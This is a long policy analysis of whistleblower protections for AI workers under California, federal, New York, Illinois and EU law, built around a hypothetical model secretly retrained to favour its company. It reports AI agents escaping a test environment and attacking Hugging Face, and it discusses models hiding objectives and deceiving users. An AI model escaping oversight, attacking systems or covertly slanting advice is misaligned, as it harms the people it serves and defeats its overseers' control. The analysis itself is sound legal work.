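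CalChamber and two technology trade associations had objected to the whistleblower rules as a whole. In a joint letter that appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), they argued that existing law already covered AI whistleblowing. They preferred to protect only reports of illegal acts, which they considered a clearer standard, and called the phrase "specific and substantial danger" subjective. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version to the Public Press, saying that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that companies also worried about their trade secrets.

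The concern that protecting contractors would expose trade secrets is weaker than it sounds, because SB 53 protects only reports to government and to people inside the company. A protected contractor would have had no more right than an employee to give secrets to a rival or a newspaper. LawAI notes that AI companies often rely on contractors for safety work, including evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

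Critics also object to the threshold. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and neither would a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not count either, whatever its scale. New York's general whistleblower law sets no minimum number of deaths. Luskin calls the California definitions unprecedented and fears that they will discourage employees with reasonable concerns, who cannot predict how much damage a new technology might do.

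A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk under SB 53 before anyone is hurt, and any employee can report a violation that has hurt nobody. The Public Press goes too far when it reports that the law generally protects employees only once harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. The requirement of death or injury is part of the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines who counts as a covered employee, not what they can report.

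Wiener's main defence of the law is that it protects some reports about practices that are dangerous but lawful. LawAI gives more weight to the new legal duties, because every employee can report a breach of them. It says that SB 53 lets employees contradict a company's statements about its safety framework for the first time, though only to the authorities. The law did widen what people can report, but the critics have a stronger complaint that neither statute protects a contractor who sees the same false statement.

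### Deadlines, and where there are none

SB 53 sets several deadlines for companies and very few for the government.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Developer tells an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |
| Developer reports any other critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
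| Large developer publishes a material change to its framework, with reasons | 30 days |
| Large developer updates the person who used the anonymous channel | Every month |
| Large developer shares those reports with officers and directors, except anyone accused | Every quarter |
| Large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets |
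| Attorney General sends the Legislature and Governor an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports | Every year from January 2027 |
| Company finishes investigating an employee's report | None |
| Attorney General acts on an employee's report | None |

The 24-hour and 15-day limits apply to the company, and only to critical safety incidents, so an employee's report about anything else does not start them. The annual summary will combine reports and leave out identifying details, so legislators might learn from it that employees had made a dozen reports, but not which companies the reports concerned. The first summary is due in 2027, so there is no official count yet of how many people have used the law.

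The Attorney General has no duty to investigate a report. LawAI adds that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its conduct. The government may also lack expertise. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not give the number of respondents. They also report that the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert.

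Events in 2026 give some idea of how quickly the Attorney General's office can act. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The likely reason is that nobody died or was injured. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation anyway and announced it in August. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) announced a subpoena in late September, and the state sued OpenAI on 16 November.

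The lawsuit came about four months after the attack, which is fast for a case this complex. But the attack was public and had an identifiable victim. A confidential tip about biased shopping advice would probably wait longer for attention.

The attack also led to calls to strengthen the law. In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). OpenAI had previously opposed the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of how to implement the law, concludes that California still has to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a proposal from December to station independent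 auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. No amendment to the whistleblower sections appears to have passed in 2026.

### The test case under SB 53

If one of the 34 employees who can open the training records discovered that the chief executive had the model retrained to favour the company, this would almost certainly not count as a catastrophic risk. The nearest fit in the definition is a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be theft by false pretense if a person did it. A shop owner who pays for an inferior service because of biased advice has arguably lost money to a deception, but the legislator's aide has lost no property. The definition also requires a risk of more than $1 billion in losses from a single incident, whereas slanted advice causes small losses over many separate conversations. A fall in a rival company's share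 price would not count toward the total, because section 1107.2 excludes lost equity value.

The ban on false statements looks more promising, since the company has published something untrue. However, it covers only statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk and, for large developers, whether they follow their frameworks. The company's account of its model's values is normally a separate document from its framework, and misleading people about whose interests the model serves differs from misleading them about weapons or loss of control.

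That could change if the company had made the right promises in its framework. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company governs itself internally and protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes, including by insiders. Suppose the invented company's framework commits it to log every training run, have the safety team review it, and test each new version for hidden objectives. If the six people who retrained the model skipped those steps to hide what they were doing, the company would have failed to follow its framework. If it then claimed to have followed the framework, it would also have made a false statement. Any employee could report either violation. But the first violation would be the missing review, so a company that carried out its review and approved the slant might not have violated SB 53.

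The law also requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. It does not define that phrase, but a large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A company could plausibly decide that modest retraining, which leaves the model's dangerous capabilities unchanged, does not qualify.

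Even if it did qualify, the report would not have to describe the model's values, so the company could leave out the slant. The report must cover matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The requirement would help the employee mainly if the company's own criteria called for a report and the company published none, because the employee could then disclose that violation.

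A covered employee who honestly suspected one of these violations could use the anonymous channel even with weak evidence. The company would then have to give the report to its directors within about three months, and would not have to show it to the chief executive. This is the most definite timetable SB 53 offers in the test case. It applies only if the employee is covered, the company is a large developer, and the report alleges a breach of SB 53. The company would not have to accept a report through this channel if it alleged only that the company was deceiving its customers.

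### The argument from consumer protection

The employee's best argument probably rests on California's unfair competition law rather than SB 53. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and misleading advertising. The company tells customers in its published values that the model will not favour the company, but has secretly trained it to do so. Some customers presumably pay for the model partly because of that assurance. If this violates section 17200, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it to any government agency, even if SB 53 does not cover the employee and nobody has been physically harmed. Federal trade secret immunity should also cover a confidential report of the suspected violation to an official.

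California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites section 17200 and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". It claims, among other things, that OpenAI assured people that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the accusation as one of "deceptive safety claims".

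These are still allegations, and they concern a cyberattack on another company. But the suit shows that the Attorney General, the state's chief law enforcement officer, believes an AI company can violate section 17200 by misdescribing how it handles its models. Section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause, and it would be hard to call the employee's legal theory unreasonable while the Attorney General is arguing a version of it in court. The suit also gives some support to the trade associations' claim that existing law already protected many AI whistleblowers.

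The company would probably reply that its published values are aspirations, and that every developer admits its models sometimes fall short. This defence works much better for a model that went wrong by accident than for one that six people retrained on purpose. The company might also say that favouring its own products is ordinary business, as when a supermarket promotes its own brand. That is true, but supermarkets don't usually publicly promise not to.

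The argument is weaker for the legislator's aide because the aide may not be a paying customer, and a company's opinions about a pending bill are close to political speech, which the First Amendment strongly protects. A careful lawyer would build the report around the shop owner and mention the aide second.

Evidence could also be a problem. An employee who has found only a file of oddly slanted training examples may not yet have reasonable cause to believe that the company is deceiving anyone. Comparing the model's answers before and after the retraining would help. The six people who carried out the order have much better grounds because they know its purpose.

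The six could also refuse to take part. Section 1102.5 protects employees who refuse illegal conduct as well as those who report it, as Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law* explains. Refusing is riskier because the refusal provision refers to activity that would break the law, not activity that the employee reasonably believes would break it. If a court later decided that the retraining was lawful, an employee who had reported it might still be protected, while one who had refused to do it might not.

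A well-informed employee who took the shop owner's case to the Attorney General would therefore probably be protected, whatever their job at the company. The Attorney General could then choose to demand the training records, refer the matter elsewhere or do nothing. The public would most likely learn of the change only if the state sued or the company admitted it.

### If a single engineer made the change

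In the variant of the test case, one engineer slants the model without permission. This comes closer to the wording of SB 53, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights. The change in the main case is hard to call unauthorised, because the chief executive approved it.

The company would still have nothing to report within 15 days, because the version of the definition that governs company reports requires the modification to cause death or bodily injury. The Labor Code version also counts loss of property, which might include the shop owner's wasted money, but that version only helps determine which employees are covered. The staff who guard the weights against tampering would have a good claim to be covered.

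A colleague who discovered the change would most likely tell a manager. Section 1102.5 would protect that report if the colleague reasonably believed that the engineer had broken a law, such as one against tampering with computer systems. Its text does not require that the employer broke the law. Retaliation is also less likely, since the leaders are victims of the change. They could have the model corrected within days.

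They might not tell anyone else. If the company's framework promised controls that the engineer had managed to bypass, the company might have violated SB 53 and would have a reason to keep quiet. If the controls worked as described and the engineer still got around them, the company might have violated nothing. Either way, SB 53 does not require the company to tell the shop owner that the advice was biased. If the leaders learned of the slant and kept it because it helped sales, they would be knowingly deceiving their customers, and an employee could use the same consumer-protection argument as in the main case.

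## Federal bills to protect AI whistleblowers

An AI engineer in Seattle or New York usually cannot rely on California's whistleblower laws, and even in California a contractor who sees a danger has little protection. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed federal statutes that would cover these workers, but Congress had not passed one by 8 December 2026.

### What federal law covers now

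No general federal whistleblower statute covers private employees, so an AI worker has to rely on a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. The most useful candidates are two financial laws: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which it passed after the financial crisis.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud to a federal agency, to Congress or to a supervisor. It covers mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, and other federal offences involving fraud against shareholders. The Department of Labor at first read the Act narrowly. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) reports that the department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employer was a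 private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the Act to subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court applied it to employees of a public company's contractors.

Whether AI staff have this protection therefore depends largely on whether their employer is publicly traded. Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Microsoft are, so the Act covers their American employees. OpenAI and Anthropic developed as private companies, and the Act generally covers a private company's staff only once it lists shares or otherwise has to file public reports with the SEC. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, August 2026) still described employees at many leading labs as depending on company-controlled tender offers to sell their equity, which is typical of private companies. An employee of a private lab that supplies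 a listed company could try to use *Lawson*, but the contractor in that case managed mutual funds, and extending the ruling to a company that supplies a chatbot would be ambitious.

Dodd-Frank applies to private companies too, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the law's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported a possible securities violation to the SEC. An employee who believes that a private lab lied to its investors could use this protection, but a concern that the lab's model is dangerous would qualify only if the danger also made something the lab told investors untrue.

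Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in legal protection with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government beforehand that a model might break out of its test environment.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. Its original sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats. The House version is H.R. 3460.

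The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means. The employee does not have to show that a theft occurred or that the company broke a law.

An AI violation can be any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. In every case, the whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief, as under section 1102.5.

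The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that it isn't limited to frontier developers or even to AI companies. A hospital technician who reports an illegal use of diagnostic software could rely on it. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, which excludes unpaid testers and probably the staff of outside evaluation groups.

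A whistleblower could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They could also report to any member or committee of Congress, which SB 53 does not clearly allow. Reporters are not on the list, and disclosure to Congress is the closest any of these laws comes to a route to the public. The Constitution shields members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in the chamber, so a single senator could make an employee's report public there.

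The bill does not create an office to receive reports. LawAI recommends a hotline or a designated agency, ideally one that already handles sensitive information about AI security. Without either, employees must work out for themselves who "the appropriate regulatory official" is, because the United States has no general AI regulator.

Another potential problem is that the bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, and federal trade secret immunity applies only when someone reports a suspected violation of law. If an employee revealed secret test results to warn of a danger that broke no law, the company might argue that the disclosure was itself unlawful. A court might reject that argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that extends the immunity to such disclosures.

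### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

The phrase comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which has covered federal employees for decades. The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, who told a newspaper in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and a major commuter road less safe. The government dismissed her. A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. A danger that depends on speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify. In 2010 the court found that her warning about the road did qualify, and the board that hears federal employees' cases later ordered the government to reinstate her.

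Chambers feared more traffic accidents, a harm far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues are right that courts have not required a catastrophe. But the court's test may be harder to meet for the dangers that most worry some AI researchers. An engineer who fears that a future model will escape human control is describing a grave danger, but cannot easily show that it is likely or imminent. The engineer would have a much stronger case with test results from a model that the company is about to release.

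S. 1792 treats an employer's failure to respond appropriately to a danger as the violation, rather than the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues call this condition, which the older law lacks, unprecedented in federal whistleblowing law and want Congress to delete it. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

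The rule about reasonable belief softens this condition, since the employee would need only reasonable grounds for thinking the response inadequate. But a junior tester often doesn't know what management has done about a warning. The condition would discourage the people who see a danger first, and its benefit is unclear.

### Complaints and remedies

A dismissed worker would first complain to the Department of Labor, within 90 days of the retaliation. The bill borrows this procedure from a law that protects airline employees. The burdens of proof are essentially the same as under SB 53, so the employer bears the heavier burden once the worker shows that the report contributed to the punishment.

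If the Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the worker can sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. Gitau and colleagues read the time limit for suing as six years from the retaliation or three years from learning the key facts, whichever is later, but never more than ten years. A worker can sue only after complaining to the Department, so someone who missed the 90-day deadline for complaining might be unable to sue even within the six years.

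Even with favourable rules, it is difficult to prove why an employee was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. That would help in a case with this timing, but it would also give a badly performing employee a reason to file a report.

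Under the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a worker who wins a retaliation claim gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract can waive these rights, and an employer cannot force the worker into arbitration before they seek a remedy. Because arbitration is usually private, this limit makes the public more likely to learn of the dispute.

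The bill does not fine the employer. Gitau and colleagues suggest penalties of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that would be up to $100 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $10,000 for retaliation.

### Three gaps in the bills

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal bills but identify three gaps. The first is that the bills help only employees who have already spoken up. A company could still ask every employee to sign an agreement as broad as OpenAI's old exit papers. The agreement would be unenforceable against a protected report, but an employee might not know that. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they have no legal force.

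Financial law already prohibits agreements that restrict whistleblowing. Under the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which the OpenAI whistleblowers invoked in 2024, imposing such an agreement is a violation even if it silences no one. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 financial year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI would let the government act against a contract before any employee risked speaking out.

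Another gap concerns outside testers. A researcher from an evaluation group may find that a lab reported its safety results selectively. The lab does not employ the researcher and may not pay the group, but it can retaliate by withdrawing access to the model. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point to a 2013 defence law that protects employees of federal contractors even though the government does not employ them. Their proposal would cover invited testers, but not academics who study a public model without an agreement.

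The third gap concerns equity. The bills do not specify whether cancelling a whistleblower's shares counts as retaliation, and a court might consider the value of a private company's shares too speculative to award. If an engineer with a $300,000 salary lost the job and won it back three years later, double back pay on the salary would come to $1.8 million. Stock awards at OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million a year would have added $4.5 million, and the engineer might recover none of it. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence in the bill could fix this.

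S. 1792 also does not protect someone who refuses an illegal order. In the test case, if one of the six people who retrain the model declined to take part and told nobody, they would have no claim under the bill. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code might protect them, but only if the order was actually illegal.

### Arguments against the bills

LawAI observed in 2025 that whistleblower protection was less controversial than other AI legislation, even among people in the industry who usually oppose regulation. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 organisations that endorsed Grassley's bill, including AI safety groups and employment and consumer advocates. The bill seems to have stalled more because of Congress's priorities than because of organised opposition.

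One reasonable objection is that protecting every disclosure about frontier models would expose trade secrets and, as LawAI warns, might help a hostile government copy a dangerous capability. S. 1792 largely avoids this by protecting only reports made to the government or inside the company. Another objection is that the bill's wording about danger is subjective. California's trade associations said this of a similar phrase when they opposed SB 53, though the federal wording has more case law behind it.

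The bill's definition of AI is a more serious weakness. It covers any system that learns from data and improves, except common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. Employers in almost every industry could therefore face claims, although the bill's supporters mostly talk about a handful of labs. Congress may have good reasons to protect workers who report misuse of AI in banks and hospitals, but those employers have had little part in the debate.

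### The defence bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy, with protections that Sayidali and colleagues call nearly identical. Congress has passed the defence bill every year since 1961, so legislators often attach measures to it that would not get a vote by themselves. According to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792 was still in the Senate's health, education and labour committee.

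Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment strengthens the original by extending protection to contractors. But the 2025 text of S. 1792 already covers independent contractors, so the two probably do not differ on this point.

It was uncertain whether the amendment would become law. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version of the defense bill that the full House had passed with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. On 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee released a compromise between the two chambers, which is 4,110 pages long according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026).

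That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists no AI whistleblower section under procurement or research. Negotiators may still have kept the amendment, since an employment measure would fit better in a later part, such as the division headed "Other Matters". The text could also still change. Smith reports that the Senate wanted to combine the defence bill with other legislation, including a government funding measure.

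### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much broader proposal in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and large ones to undergo outside audits. It would also override some state AI laws for three years. The sponsors circulated it as a discussion draft for comment and had not formally introduced it by July.

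The draft's whistleblower section copies most of S. 1792, including the complaint procedure, double back pay and the bar on forced arbitration, but it leaves out security vulnerabilities and defines an AI violation only as a violation of federal law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the section's scope in the same way. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) calls the lack of effective whistleblower protection a serious defect, because California and other states already protect people who report illegal acts.

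The draft does not make clear whether it protects warnings about danger. The section also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, one of which contains the words "substantial and specific danger". A whistleblower could argue that this covers such warnings. The company would reply that those paragraphs concern only people who work for the government, and the sponsors' summary, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, mentions only violations of federal AI law. Bullock notes that Trahan's office has signalled it might strengthen the section, and an explicit reference to danger would remove the doubt.

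Section 121 of the draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock thinks this would cover at least the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that a court would probably not limit it to those three. The draft exempts laws of general applicability, so section 1102.5 and California's unfair competition law should remain enforceable, but SB 53's duty to publish and follow a safety framework probably would not.

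The effect on SB 53's own whistleblower sections is harder to predict. They regulate how a developer treats its staff, not how it trains a model, so California could argue that the override doesn't cover them. But they apply only to frontier developers, so a company would argue that they are AI laws. If the company won, employees who assess catastrophic risks would lose their protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, and the draft might not replace it.

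The sponsors, by contrast, say in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, that the draft would make leading state whistleblower laws nationwide standards. That is true for employees in states with weak protection, who would gain a federal claim and could report breaches of new federal safety duties. But those duties would expire after three years, and the whistleblower section would then protect fewer kinds of reports.

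A coalition of whistleblower groups had already opposed this kind of bargain in a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025). The groups supported S. 1792, but not in exchange for an override of state laws. They argued that protection for reporting violations is worth much less when there are fewer laws to violate.

According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a third proposal in September, an AI safety bill prompted largely by Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so the same concern applies.

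### The test case under federal law

A model that gives a shop owner biased advice about AI services is not a substantial and specific danger to public safety or health. The legislator's aide is a slightly stronger example, because a company that quietly influences AI legislation could eventually affect national security. But that depends on a long chain of events, and the court's test in Chambers excludes speculative harm. The example would be stronger if the model also slanted its advice to military officials choosing weapons software.

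The employee would do better to allege a violation of federal law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a false claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. The secret retraining fits that description, for much the same reasons it may violate California's unfair competition law. Under S. 1792, an employee or contractor anywhere in the country could report this to the FTC or to a member of Congress. The Great American AI Act, as worded, would also cover the report, although its sponsors' summary describes narrower coverage.

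If the company's shares were publicly traded, the employee might already have protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. Selling a service over the internet on a promise the seller knows is false could be wire fraud, one of the crimes that law covers. Some courts have required a closer connection to shareholders, so the employee's lawyer would also check the company's reports to investors for statements about the model's neutrality.

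Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code already protects employees in the state who report to the FTC. S. 1792 would add double back pay, coverage for contractors, and protection for reports to a member of Congress, who could make the matter public, but it would not require the FTC to investigate.

S. 1792 could cover the variant with the single engineer. If one person could retrain the deployed model without anyone noticing, the same weakness might let that person copy it. A colleague could report that weakness as a security vulnerability without deciding whether the biased advice was illegal.

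### How long a retaliation claim could take

Suppose S. 1792 is in force and the company dismisses an employee a week after they report the change to the FTC. Under the borrowed airline procedure, the Department of Labor should investigate within 60 days. If it finds reasonable cause, it can order the company to reinstate the employee while the case continues. Either side then has 30 days to request a hearing, and the Department should issue its final order within 120 days after the hearing ends. The law sets no fixed limit on how long the hearing can take.

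If the Department has not issued a decision within about six months, the employee can go to court. Federal civil cases that reach trial often take around three years, and an appeal can add another year. An employee whom the Department does not reinstate early could therefore wait three to five years for a final result, though many cases settle sooner.

The company could release several new models in that time. The claim would also cover only whether the company punished the employee for reporting. A jury could award the employee double back pay without deciding whether the model's advice was biased, and the shop owner might still be using the model.

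## Rules in New York, Illinois and the European Union

While Congress debates federal protection, New York already protects workers who report a dangerous practice even if it breaks no law. Illinois has a similar law and will add rules for AI staff on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The whistleblower law sets deadlines for answering a report and, under certain conditions, protects an employee who goes to the press.

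### New York's general law

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) applies to any employer. It protects a worker who reports an employer practice that the worker reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers former employees and individual contractors, so a freelance tester in New York has the protection that California's legislators removed from SB 53.

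The law once covered only current employees who reported an actual violation that also endangered the public, according to an article on JD Supra. Courts also interpreted danger narrowly. In a 2011 decision published by Leagle, a court held that an employer's alleged failure to check whether job applicants could legally work was not a substantial and specific danger. Today a worker who reported the same failure could rely on the violation alone, without showing such a danger.

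Workers can report to a supervisor or to a "public body", which includes courts, regulators, the police, and any member of Congress or a state legislature, along with their staff, but not journalists. Before going to a public body, the worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. The worker can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that telling the supervisor would lead to concealment or the destruction of evidence, or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. Exceptions also cover risks to children and threats of physical harm. A worker who wrongly assumes that an exception applies could lose protection. California does not require workers to tell a supervisor first.

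A worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay and legal costs, plus a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, for wilful violations, punitive damages. Retaliation includes threatening to report the immigration status of a worker or their family, which could matter in an industry that employs many foreign researchers. But if a claim has no basis in law or fact, the court can make the worker pay the employer's legal fees.

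### What the RAISE Act adds

The RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains no whistleblower terms. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reports that an earlier version of the bill required employers to post notices of workers' rights and let workers who suffered retaliation ask a court for an injunction.

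Section 740 makes up for much of this loss because the RAISE Act leaves rights under other laws intact. Like SB 53, the Act also places new duties on developers, so employees will have more violations to report. But New York will not require an anonymous internal channel, as SB 53 does, or specifically ban contracts that stop AI staff from reporting.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive reports of critical safety incidents, including from the public. The office must review developers' reports but "may" review others, so an employee who submits a report has no guarantee that anyone will read it.

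### The test case in New York

Suppose one of the 34 employees who can open the training records works in New York and discovers the change. Biased shopping advice doesn't endanger anyone's health or safety, so the employee would argue, as in California, that the company is deceiving its customers, which section 349 of New York's General Business Law forbids.

The employee could report this to the state Attorney General or a legislator. Legislative staff count as a public body, so the employee could also tell the aide who received the slanted advice about the AI bill. The aide would then know to distrust that advice, and a legislator could make the matter public.

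The duty to tell a supervisor first is the main obstacle. Someone who has found only a file of odd training examples doesn't know who ordered them, and asking a manager could alert people who could delete the file. That employee would have to rely on the exception for concealment. The contradiction with the company's published values is decent but not conclusive evidence of concealment. The six people who did the retraining are in a better position because they know the chief executive ordered it, and can plausibly say that the person with the power to correct the problem already knows about it.

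Unlike California's section 1102.5, section 740 also seems to protect any of the six who refuse to take part because they reasonably but mistakenly believe the retraining is illegal.

It is less clear whether Section 740 protects an employee who tells a manager about a single rogue engineer. The section covers a practice "of the employer", which may not include a change that an engineer makes against the company's wishes. The employee might therefore have no protection, though the company would have little reason to punish them. If the company's leaders found out and kept the change, it would become the company's own practice.

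In either case, section 740 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to respond.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had approved of it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The law's whistleblower section closely follows SB 53, with the same limit to covered employees and the same kind of anonymous internal channel. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish and follow a safety framework until 2028.

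The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lacks several protections that SB 53 contains. It has no special burden of proof, no temporary court orders for dismissed employees and no award of legal fees. It does not list retaliation as a finable offence, and it gives employees no right to sue under the Act itself.

An employee would therefore sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which is broader than SB 315 in some respects. It covers employees in any role who tell a government agency, a supervisor or a board member about a substantial and specific danger, and it requires only a good-faith belief that the danger exists. It also covers some reports to a supervisor at another organisation that contracts with the employer. This might protect an AI company's employee who tells an outside evaluation firm about a problem, if that firm then informs the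 company.

SB 315 adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that protects any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new AI law. Most of the neighbouring provisions specify who may receive a report, but this one does not, so a court could read it as covering a disclosure to a newspaper. No court has considered the question, and legislators may have overlooked it. An employee who gave confidential records to a reporter could still face a trade secret claim.

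SB 315 also probably contains a drafting error. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A judge would probably read the exemption as the legislators intended, but an employee who fears exposure might not want to depend on that.

### How EU law covers reports about AI

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that put AI models on the European market. Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports that someone has infringed the Act. Member states must each pass national laws that meet the directive's minimum standard, so the details differ between countries.

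Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Council of the European Union (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and lists later dates only for those high-risk rules. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that before August, someone who reported a breach of the AI Act was protected only if the matter also fell under another area of EU law, such as consumer protection or privacy.

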